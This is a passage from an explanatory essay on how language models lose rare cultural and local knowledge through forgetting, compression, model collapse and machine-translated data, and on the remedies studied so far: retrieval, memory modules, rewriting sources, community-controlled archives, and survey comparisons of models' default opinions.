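Li and colleagues found a milder disagreement between written sources and members of a culture. They asked 257 people born in eight countries, all now living in the United States, whether particular items were typical of their cultures. The answers mostly agreed with the document search, more closely for clothing than for food. But the search linked Western-style bridal gowns to India and business suits to Japan, though neither is emblematic of the country it was linked to. People in both countries do wear these clothes, so the documents weren't wrong, but they differed from how people saw their own culture.

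Researchers could measure how often models repeat outsiders' versions by collecting cases in which a community disputes the published account and checking which version a model gives. It would be harder to measure how much of the training text about a people comes from its own members, even when a developer publishes all of that text. Dodge and colleagues point out that web pages often lack information about their authors.

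## Do later steps and AI-written text deepen the loss?

A model that has learned how a village celebrates its harvest can still lose that knowledge later. Developers often train a finished model on new material, and many people run copies shrunk to fit smaller computers. Text that models write also ends up on the web, where developers may collect it to train later models.

### Further training and spare capacity

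Further training, including post-training, changes weights that already hold older knowledge, so the model often gets worse at things it could do before. Researchers call this forgetting. Post-training can also change the opinions a model expresses.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether models forget because they have run out of capacity. They pretrained one small model on 20 tokens per parameter and another on about 17,000, then trained both on Spanish while penalizing changes to what they had already learned. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had little spare capacity, and it lost more English as its Spanish improved.

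Olmo 3 and Prelude fall between these two, but some small models were trained on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so small models with very long training are probably the most likely to forget. It is hard to say at what ratio forgetting starts in large models, because most models in these experiments had at most 46 million parameters.

Developers can reduce forgetting with replay, which means mixing older material into the new training. Marek and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss:

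total loss = loss on new text + λ × change in predictions on old text

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the change in predictions, and the developer chooses λ. Smaller weight updates also reduce forgetting but require many more training steps.

The text used for replay can even come from the model itself. A model with 2 million parameters learned four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and sorting digits. Without replay, it completely lost the earlier tasks. It kept them all when the researchers had a frozen copy of the model write examples of those tasks for replay. The researchers also taught a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With replay text that the model had written, its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge hardly fell.

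Such tests would barely detect the loss of a village's history, and replay may not prevent it. If a model writes about the village in one of every 10 million passages, a replay set of 200,000 passages has only about a 2% chance of including it. The penalty might still protect the history indirectly by limiting how far the weights move. Forgetting doesn't always erase a fact completely, since O'Neill and colleagues found traces of facts that a model could no longer state.

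### How to shrink a finished model

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, describe the simplest method, which divides each weight w by a step size Δ and rounds the result to a whole number:

q = round(w/Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

N is the number of bits. With 4 bits and a largest weight of 0.7, the step is 0.1. A weight of 0.34 becomes 3, which the model later converts back to 0.3, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. At 4 bits per weight, the larger Olmo 3 model would take up about 16 gigabytes instead of 64.

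One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its step size, so better methods give each small group of weights its own step size. Many methods also run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors do the most damage.

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually the smallest ones or those that contribute least to the output. Some methods remove entire layers.

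Allen-Zhu and Li's models kept only about a third of their knowledge after their weights were rounded to 4 bits, but the researchers had filled them with as many facts as they could. A model with spare capacity might lose less.

### Early evidence from photographs

The worry that shrinking models harms rare cases most came from image recognition. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned models that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained 30 models at each level of pruning to tell real effects from chance.

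| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Categories affected significantly more or less than average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

Overall accuracy barely changed at first, but some categories lost much more than others. The damage from 8-bit quantization was less uneven, affecting 119 or 144 categories depending on the method.

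Hooker and colleagues also identified the images that pruned and unpruned models usually labeled differently. These images were difficult even for the unpruned models, which got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. People who examined a sample found that 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images, so not every disagreement meant that the pruned models had lost something useful.

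A follow-up, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020), looked at models that judge whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Pruning disproportionately affected images from groups that were scarce in the training data. It seemed reasonable to expect that a shrunken language model would lose its rarest facts first.

### Do language models lose rare facts first?

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, found nearly the opposite. They shrank three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using various methods at various strengths, for a total of 105 combinations. They then divided the PopQA questions into three equal groups by the popularity of their subjects and calculated each group's retention:

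retention = accuracy after shrinking / accuracy before shrinking

In 104 of the 105 combinations, the models kept a larger share of their correct answers about the least popular subjects than about the most popular ones. They usually still answered more questions about popular subjects correctly, because their accuracy on those subjects had started about 30 percentage points higher.

This result depends on how we measure loss. Some right answers on PopQA are guesses, and a shrunken model can probably still make many of them. Retention could therefore stay high even if the model has lost many rare facts, as the invented figures below illustrate.

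| Out of 100 questions | Popular subjects | Obscure subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesses, before and after | 10 | 10 |
| Facts recalled before shrinking | 40 | 5 |
| Facts recalled after shrinking | 28 | 2 |
| Retention | 76% | 80% |
| Share of recalled facts lost | 30% | 60% |

Here the model lost a larger share of its rare facts, but retention makes them look safer.

Wu and colleagues also counted how many previously right answers became wrong. Unlike retention, this loss rate excludes questions that a shrunken model newly gets right. On PopQA, the loss rate was higher for popular subjects in 93 combinations. On a second test, Head-to-Tail, it was higher for popular subjects in only 48 of 105 combinations, although retention was still higher for obscure subjects in 82. The loss rate doesn't remove lucky guesses either.

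Shrinking a model therefore doesn't always affect rare facts most, but these results don't show that rare facts are stored more securely than common ones. Running Calderon and colleagues' encoding test before and after shrinking would give a clearer answer, because guessing would affect the results less.

Even mild shrinking changed many individual answers. After a common form of 4-bit quantization, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Its median confidence in these new wrong answers was 50% for obscure subjects and 60% for popular ones, so a user would often have had little warning.

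### Shrinking models in other languages

Marchisio and colleagues compared the effects of quantization across languages in models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. With the simplest 4-bit method, the largest model's scores fell by an average of 0.7% in five European languages and 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Languages with less text in a large public web collection tended to lose more. That collection was only a proxy for the models' training text, which the developers had not published, and all of these languages have more text available than Amharic does.

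People noticed more damage than automatic tests detected. With a better 4-bit method, test scores fell by 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese, while native speakers' ratings fell by 16.6% and 16.0%. But the ratings measure how often people preferred the 4-bit model's answer to the original's, so a 16% drop means they preferred it 42% of the time instead of 50%. With 150 prompts, that is only just outside what chance could produce. Ratings also did not fall consistently more in languages with non-Latin scripts, since the drop in Korean was only 4.6%, the same as in Spanish.

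Newer studies differ on how unevenly quantization harms performance across languages. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Quantizing it with English sample text did not lower its scores disproportionately in other languages, and using sample text in those languages did not significantly help. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, tested small versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 at 4 bits in eight languages. The models could no longer produce valid answers in some low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts, though the affected languages differed between the two model families. Scores fell less in subjects that depend mainly on recall than in those that need several steps of reasoning.

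Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because Marchisio and colleagues also found that smaller models lost more. They point out that places where people speak languages with little text often have little computing power too. Speakers of these languages may therefore be more likely to depend on small, heavily compressed models.

Several researchers are trying to shrink models in ways that are fairer across languages. *Calibrating Beyond English* (2026) tests sample text in several languages and measures the effect on Yoruba, Hausa and others. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) adds a correction for each language to a 3-bit model, increasing its parameters by only 0.12% per language. In *LangCompress*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) have the model generate its own sample text for languages that lack suitable text. They report better translation and summarization in the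 target language.

### Why sampling thins the tail

A different kind of loss can occur when developers train a new model on text that an older one wrote. Suppose the web contains 10,000 sentences about harvest customs, only one of which describes a certain village's custom. An ideal model learns exactly how common each custom is and writes 10,000 new sentences, which then become the only training text for the next model. On average, one of the new sentences will describe the village's custom, but the chance that none of them does is

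(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

In that case, neither the next model nor any later one can learn the custom. The table shows the chance that a custom has vanished after several rounds.

| Sentences about the custom at the start | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 3 | 5% | 39% | 60% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this process model collapse. In its early stage, models lose the rare cases. If the process continued, eventually only one custom would remain. That would take thousands of rounds in this example, but many of the rarest customs would disappear in the first few.

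Real models can make rare content rarer even faster, because developers often make them favor probable words. When the temperature setting is 0.5, for instance, the software squares the probability of each possible token and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the usual custom has a probability of 95% and the alternative 5%, the model will mention the alternative only 0.3% of the time.

### Keeping the original text

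Shumailov and colleagues studied model collapse by training OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a continuation of every passage, trained the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses among when predicting real text. The first model had a perplexity of 34, and later models did worse by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

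Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced, so errors accumulated while variety shrank. The researchers generated text by searching for probable continuations, which may have reduced rare text more than random sampling would. They also measured how well the models predicted text in general, not how many rare facts they retained.

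Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced the old text in each round, but new web pages usually join old ones instead of replacing them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss on held-out stories rose from round to round when each model's stories replaced the previous collection, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to everything that came before.

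They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest data make up 1/i of the collection in round i, and the error they add is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the total error stays below a fixed limit.

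This is good evidence against the prediction that models must eventually become useless, but weaker evidence that they keep rare knowledge. The children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and probably contained few obscure facts. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, but the models still stopped producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data.

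Text can stay in the collection and still become too rare to learn. Suppose developers keep the original 10,000 sentences about harvest customs and add 90,000 model-written sentences that don't mention the village. The original sentence about the village's custom drops from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, which could put the custom below the threshold frequency. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes another remedy, regularly adding new human writing, but this would help a model learn the custom only if some of that writing was about the village.

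### Is AI-written text less varied?

How much AI-written text thins the tail depends partly on how varied it is. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics in 200 different ways each. They used software to split the responses into 70 million claims and group the ones that meant the same thing. If a share pᵢ of the claims falls into group i, the diversity of a model's output is

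D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model that makes four claims equally often has a diversity of 4. If it makes one of them 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, its diversity is about 1.2.

Diversity rose between 2022 and 2025 in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest score, 2,621, but the top 40 or so Google results for each topic scored at least 3,110. A person who read those pages would find a wider range of claims than one who asked GPT-5 about the topic in many ways. Models that looked up web pages before answering gave more varied responses, although this helped less for countries with less varied search results.

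Larger models produced less diverse claims than smaller ones, even though larger models learn more rare facts. Small models probably make more mistakes, and each new mistake counted as another claim because Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true. The rise in diversity over time also does not prove that models learned more of the long tail, because the researchers chose only topics with reasonably full English Wikipedia articles.

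They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The models' answers reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and didn't reflect the local articles significantly more for any. All the questions were in English, so this doesn't show what the models would say in the local language. But if people publish these answers, the answers will add more to the English account of a country's history than to the local one.

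### Machine translation in small Wikipedias

For some small languages, AI-written text already makes up much of what is online. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025). The magazine also reviewed the Wikipedia in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found machine-translated passages in more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences. When Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he deleted almost everything, because people who didn't speak the language had written nearly all of it.

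Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of text in a small language, so a model may learn the language partly from bad translations. If people then use that model to translate more articles, its mistakes could spread further. Keeping the original text would help less than it did with the children's stories, because there is little original text and developers may not be able to tell it from the translations.

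Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, argues that this kind of feedback could wear away languages themselves. Translation systems tend to choose common words and constructions, so rarer grammatical forms and ways of speaking may gradually disappear from the text that both people and models learn from. This is a position paper and does not measure the effect.

The Wikipedia estimates show that machine translation has reached the training text of small languages, but they don't measure how much it has harmed the models. Researchers could measure this by asking native speakers to mark the machine-translated articles in one of these Wikipedias, then training one model with those articles and another without them. Native speakers would also have to judge the results, because an automatic test built from the same Wikipedia might give a higher score to a model that repeats Wikipedia's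 mistakes.

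## Can lost knowledge be restored?

The remedy depends on how the knowledge was lost. Recording elders' stories helps when nobody has written them down, but not when a model has already trained on a page containing them and learned nothing from it.

| Why the model can't produce the fact | What could help |
|---|---|
| The training text never contained it | Recording it from people who know it, or retrieval if a document exists somewhere |
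| The text contained it, but the model didn't learn it | Retrieval, rewriting the source many times, a separate memory for rare facts |
| The weights encode it, but the model can't recall it | Thinking before answering, hints, retrieval |
| Later training or shrinking removed or distorted it | Replay, gentler shrinking, retrieval |

Retrieval can help in every row, as long as somebody has written the fact down where software can find it.

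### Looking up the answer

In retrieval, software looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can read the answer instead of recalling it. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, built a typical system for multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture:

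1. Software cuts 5,848 Spanish Wikipedia articles into passages of up to 512 tokens.
2. A second model, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The embedding model does the same with the question and its four possible answers, and software picks the five passages with the closest lists.
4. The language model reads those passages and chooses an answer.

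A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters answered 60.2% of the questions correctly from its weights alone and 93.4% when given the passages. On a smaller set of literature questions in Portuguese, the passages raised its score from 53.4% to 93.2%.

These conditions are close to ideal. Each question came from one of the articles, so the collection always contained the answer, and the software searched only the right category, such as music or food. The collection had 1,306 articles on music but only 140 on crafts. Poulenard and colleagues point out that Wikipedia underrepresents knowledge that people pass on by word of mouth or by working together.

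*Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) let Gemini 1.5 Flash search the web for answers to BLEnD's questions about everyday life. Search raised its accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%. For example, when asked to pick Ethiopia's most popular sports team from four options, the model chose Real Madrid without search and correctly chose the Ethiopian Coffee club with it. The researchers also tried a collection of cultural facts from four existing sources, but the collection lacked many of the answers and raised accuracy on the Ethiopia questions to 62.9% at best.

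Searching made the model more likely to stereotype people. The researchers asked it to guess a person's nationality from a description such as "a fighter", and allowed it to say it was unsure. It chose the stereotyped nationality considerably more often when it could search. People from ten countries also rated stories the model had set in their own country. They found the stories written with search no better informed about their culture than those written without it, partly because the model sometimes summarized the topic instead of telling a story.

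### When searching doesn't help

Gains on the open web can be much smaller. *MSQA* (2026) tests models on short cultural questions drawn from sources in several languages. A standard web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao-2.0-lite by 4 to 5 percentage points but left DeepSeek-V3.2 at 18.5%. Search engines index many local sites poorly, and the models sometimes misread the evidence they received.

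If no page describes a village's harvest, a search will probably return pages about the rest of the district. The model may then give the district's usual custom, the same mistake it would have made from memory, but with sources that make it more convincing.

A search may also miss a page that exists. Embedding models learn from text too, and *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that they also have a long-tail problem. It cites earlier tests in which these models worked mainly for names that were common in their training text, and did far worse than keyword search on simple questions about particular people and places. A keyword search can match a village's name without having learned anything about the village, so using both methods seems sensible.

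*Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) improves retrieval for rare facts by searching with several wordings of the same relation. With ten passages in the prompt, Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, gave exactly the right answer for 67.4% of common facts, 69.2% of moderately common ones and 56.8% of rare ones. The score on rare facts was at least 13.8 points higher than those of two earlier systems, but still 10.6 points lower than the score on common facts.

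Language affects which pages a system uses. Many systems have a second program, a reranker, that reorders the search results before the model receives them. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favor documents in English and in the language of the question. An English question about an Ethiopian village would tend to bring up English pages, though the same bias could help someone who asks in Amharic. Models are also less accurate at citing the right document when it isn't in English. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found a drop of about 8% for Spanish, 9% for French, and more for languages with less text.

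AI agents can run many searches and open web pages, but they still struggle with local material. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) has 423 handwritten questions in 13 languages, with evidence scattered across web pages, maps, videos and scanned documents. The best system answered 31.68% correctly. For about 58% of the questions, none of the five models tested with their own search tools found the answer. The questions are meant to be hard, so these scores don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary ones. *LoWAgent* (2026) tested agents on website tasks and found that they did much worse in low-resource languages than in English. Training open models on a few of the tasks helped most in the low-resource languages, so part of the gap may come from a lack of training on such tasks.

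Sometimes a system fails to detect that it needs to search, or that it has searched in the wrong language. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested ten agent systems on questions that require searching in particular languages. Even those built on capable multilingual models often failed to complete the necessary searches.

Using the model's confidence to decide when to search would miss the five villages with unusual harvests. The model is 95% confident in the usual custom for every village, so a system that searched only when confidence fell below 90% would never look up any of the five.

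### Models that learn to look facts up

Another approach is to train a model to always look up certain kinds of fact, however confident it is. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained this way, which researchers now call limited-memory language models.

They first had software extract 54.6 million facts from about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Each fact has the form (subject, relation) → value, for example (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. The software put the facts in a database and inserted a lookup into the training text wherever one of them came up. During training, the loss left out the values:

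L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over all tokens except looked-up values

During training, the model lowers its loss by learning to write a database lookup for Napoleon's birthday, not by memorizing the date. When the trained model needs such a fact, it writes a lookup, and software inserts the value from the closest entry in the database.

In one test, models wrote short biographies, and their claims were checked against a trusted source. A model with 382 million parameters that used lookups scored 31.9% for factual precision, compared with 14.0% for a model of the same size trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%.

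Zhao and colleagues also compared a 355-million-parameter version of the limited-memory model with ordinary retrieval. The limited-memory model did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%) but worse at completing statements with a missing fact (58.7% against 75.8%). The comparison is rough because, judging by the published scores, the retrieval system probably used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which was trained on different text.

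A database needs only one entry per fact, however rarely the fact appears in the training text, so a village's founding year could be as easy to look up as Napoleon's birthday. But this works only if the extraction software records the fact and the model looks it up under a similar name. Short entries suit dates better than the reasons two families give for a feud. Zhao and colleagues recommend ordinary retrieval for longer or less structured knowledge.

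In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed checked whether the facts stay out of the weights. They deleted facts from the database, switched off lookups and asked the 382-million-parameter model about them. In 12,228 tests, the model gave the deleted answer from its weights 0.11% of the time, or about 13 times. With the database intact, it had answered roughly 33% to 46% of questions correctly, depending on the database.

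When the researchers switched lookups back on, the model recovered some deleted answers from similar entries. It did so in 0.7% of tests with the original database and in 13.6% with databases they had deliberately filled with such entries. For example, after they deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the model still found Washington through an entry for the seat of the US government.

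The prompts did not include the original Wikipedia passages, so a test like Calderon and colleagues' might show that the weights encode more than 0.11% of the deleted facts. Still, the result suggests this model can recall almost nothing about a village missing from its database.

### Separate weights for rare facts

Rare facts can also stay in the weights, in a part that common text seldom changes. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple (2025) used software to sort 3.2 billion web documents into 16 groups by content, then split each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on until there were four levels. A group can have its own block of weights. When a question comes in, the software finds the matching group at each level and attaches its block to the main model.

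During training, a document changes only the main model and the blocks for its own groups. Training on a page about football therefore can't overwrite what a block for local history has learned, unless the two share a group. Rare facts make up a larger share of the text their block trains on than of the full training text. Suppose a village comes up once in every 100 million tokens, always in documents from the same third-level group. There are 4,096 groups at that level, so the village would come up about once in every 24,000 tokens of an average block's training text. But the block is much smaller than the main model, so a fact may need to make up a larger share of the block's text to be stored.

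In one test, the researchers ranked the chemical elements by how often they appear in the training text, then asked for each element's atomic number. On the rarest fifth of the elements, a model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right without memories and 83% with them. The memories added about 150 million parameters at a time, drawn from a bank of 21 billion.

The gain was smaller on seven broader tests of knowledge, where the average score rose from 49.7% to 54.9%. Some of this gain came from training on twice as many tokens. A model trained for just as long, but with the same extra block for every question, scored 51.3%, so fetching blocks that match the question accounts for 3.6 of the 5.2 points. The 1.4-billion-parameter model also did better with memories than with passages retrieved from Wikipedia (52.4% compared with 49.2%, on a slightly different version of the tests).

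Atomic numbers aren't especially obscure. Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters, got 96.6% of them right without added memory. Pouransari and colleagues did not test the method across several languages, so we don't know how well it would work for Amharic.

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of memory, DeepSeek's Engram, which is a very large table that the model uses to look up short phrases. A formula converts the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its internal activity. A gate, a number between 0 and 1, reduces their influence when they don't fit the context.

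Cheng and colleagues compared two models trained on the same text, each with 26.7 billion parameters. One of them used 5.7 billion of its parameters for the table. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the table raised accuracy from 48.8% to 50.7%. On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, accuracy rose only from 19.2% to 19.4%. A table more than three times as large raised it to 21.2%, but also made the model larger.

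The biggest gains were in other areas, such as a set of reasoning problems on which the score rose from 50.9% to 55.9%. Cheng and colleagues found that the table saves the model from piecing together familiar names, such as "Diana, Princess of Wales", in its early layers. That leaves more of the network free for other work, but a model can recognize a village's name without having stored who founded its bakery.

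### Rewriting a rare source

A developer can get a rare source into an ordinary model's weights by having another model rewrite it many times, for instance as summaries, questions and answers, or conversations, and then training on all the versions. Discarding other facts or shortening the text also makes each remaining fact more frequent, but rewriting can do this without losing any detail.

Variety seems to matter as well as repetition. In O'Neill and colleagues' 2026 experiment, a model taught with varied examples forgot far fewer invented facts than one taught with repeated statements. Those facts were simple and the researchers knew exactly what each one was, whereas a real village history is harder to rewrite without changing its meaning.

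The rewriting model may fill gaps with whatever it has learned is most common. Suppose a page says that a village celebrates the harvest in silence, and 6 of 24 rewritten versions add the dancing that is usual in the district. A new model trained on these versions could learn that the villagers dance, because all six make the same mistake. Random mistakes would differ from version to version, so training might mostly average them out.

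Song and colleagues found that open models added unsupported details when combining pairs of Wikipedia biographies. That task was harder than rewriting a single page, so rewriting may introduce fewer errors. A developer could use another model to compare each version with the original, but that model might also find the dancing plausible. Someone from the village would be more likely to notice the error.

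### Who collects the knowledge, and who controls it

If a community has never written down its customs, someone has to record them first. IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* describes how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, combined archive recordings with new ones from fluent speakers to build speech recognition for te reo Māori. Te Hiku Media reported an accuracy of 92% in 2021, better than systems from large technology companies. Software like this can turn oral history into text, which a model could then learn from or retrieve.

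Te Hiku also wants Māori to control the recordings. Its co-director, Peter-Lucas Jones, says that "in the digital world, data is like land" and warns that Indigenous people could become landless there too.

UNESCO discussed the question of control at a meeting it organized with Microsoft and the research group The GovLab in New York in September 2026. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions UNESCO published on October 21 propose "data commons", shared arrangements through which communities set the conditions for using their linguistic and cultural data. The conclusions also call for Indigenous peoples to have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of a system's design.

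The conclusions aren't binding. The practical follow-up is a six-month program of training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led projects. AIthropology Lab notes that communities still have much less money and bargaining power than the companies they deal with, one of which helped organize the meeting.

A larger effort began the same month. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the coalition includes Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation. The members' statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), supports consent and local ownership, but also wants non-proprietary data to be "open to every builder". These aims can conflict. If a community publishes its recordings for anyone to use, it can't easily impose conditions later, and it has no practical way to remove the recordings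 from models already trained on them.

Separate memories might make it easier to withdraw consent. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that the owners of some training text could also own the memory blocks that learned from it, and delete those blocks or restrict access to them. When the researchers blocked the best-matching sixteenth of one model's memory bank, its accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%. The model could still answer some questions, so deleting a block may not remove everything. Raeesi and Roed's audit found a similar problem with databases, where someone also has to find and delete the entries that resemble the deleted one.

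### Communities that don't want to be included

Some communities may not want a model to learn their language or customs. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) draws on the work of the Mixe linguist Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil and Indigenous digital activists in Mexico. It argues that communities have a collective right to decide whether their language goes into an AI model, and on what terms. On this view, a gap in a model's knowledge may be a community's choice, and a developer who fills it without asking harms that community.

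Models will probably answer questions about a community even if the community refuses to share its knowledge. An article from the United Nations (2026) warns that poor representation in training data could reduce thousands of distinct Indigenous communities to a few stereotypes. If the villagers with the old fig tree keep their account private, the colonial officer's report remains the only version a model can learn.

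But the villagers would suffer most of that harm, which is a good reason to let them decide whether privacy is worth it. They may also have a third option, which is to run an archive themselves and let models retrieve documents from it but not train on them. The villagers could later correct the archive or close it, although they would still have to trust developers not to keep copies.

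## Whose opinions and values do models express by default?

If villagers disagree about whether their school should teach religion, a model has no correct answer to give, even if its weights store every custom in the district. When the user doesn't say whose view they want, the model's default answer can favor some people's opinions even when its weights store everyone's.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

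Researchers can measure these defaults with opinion surveys. They give a model a multiple-choice question that a polling organization has already asked thousands of people. The probability the model assigns to each answer shows how often it would choose that answer if asked many times. Researchers then compare these probabilities with the share of the public that chose each answer.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. For a question with N options in order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all", their score is

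alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everybody answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The opinions of each of 60 demographic groups were closer to the general public's than any model's were, although each group is part of the public, which raises its score. Models without post-training were closest to people with moderate views and lower incomes. OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. People over 65, widowed people and Mormons were among the groups that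 every model matched poorly.

The scores for two OpenAI models show that post-training did more than move the answers toward liberals:

| Political group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (post-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The post-trained model matched every group less well, including liberals. It typically gave a single option a probability above 99%, whereas people within each group disagree with one another. Its approval of Joe Biden, for instance, was over 99%. (The two models may also have differed in their pretraining, so the comparison is rough.)

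Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 questions from two international surveys to a model from Anthropic. If P is the model's distribution of answers, Q is a country's, and M is the average of the two, their measure is

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M))

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, unlike the Wasserstein distance, ignores the order of the options, so "agree" and "strongly disagree" are equally far from "strongly agree".

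The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, but they could still differ greatly from those of even the most similar country. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. Asking the questions in Russian did not make the model's answers most similar to those of Russians.

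*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2023) placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which positions countries by their residents' answers to ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and gender equality.

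Researchers measured the straight-line distance on a map of cultural values between each of five models and 107 countries and territories. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. All five models leaned toward self-expression, but they differed on the other axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. The prompts asked the models to answer as "an average human being" or something similar, so an accurate model should have landed near the middle of the map.

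### Newer measurements

*Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with governments by having GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek vote on 5,555 United Nations resolutions. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, the three American models were closest to Russia and far from the United States, while DeepSeek was closest to France.

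This is compatible with the survey results, since a government's votes can differ from its citizens' opinions. The models often endorsed broad principles on development or arms control that the United States rejects when they are part of larger diplomatic packages. The General Assembly had also adopted every resolution in the test. GPT-5 supported nearly all of them, but so would a model that tends to agree with any proposal.

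The default also varies with the language of the question, according to *Clash of Languages* (2026), which compared political answers in 16 languages. No language had a fixed lean, and answers in two languages could be far apart on one topic and close together on the next. When the researchers grouped languages by the models' answers, the groups hardly matched a well-known division of the world into civilizations (median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match). The effect therefore doesn't appear to come from a culture that each language's speakers share.

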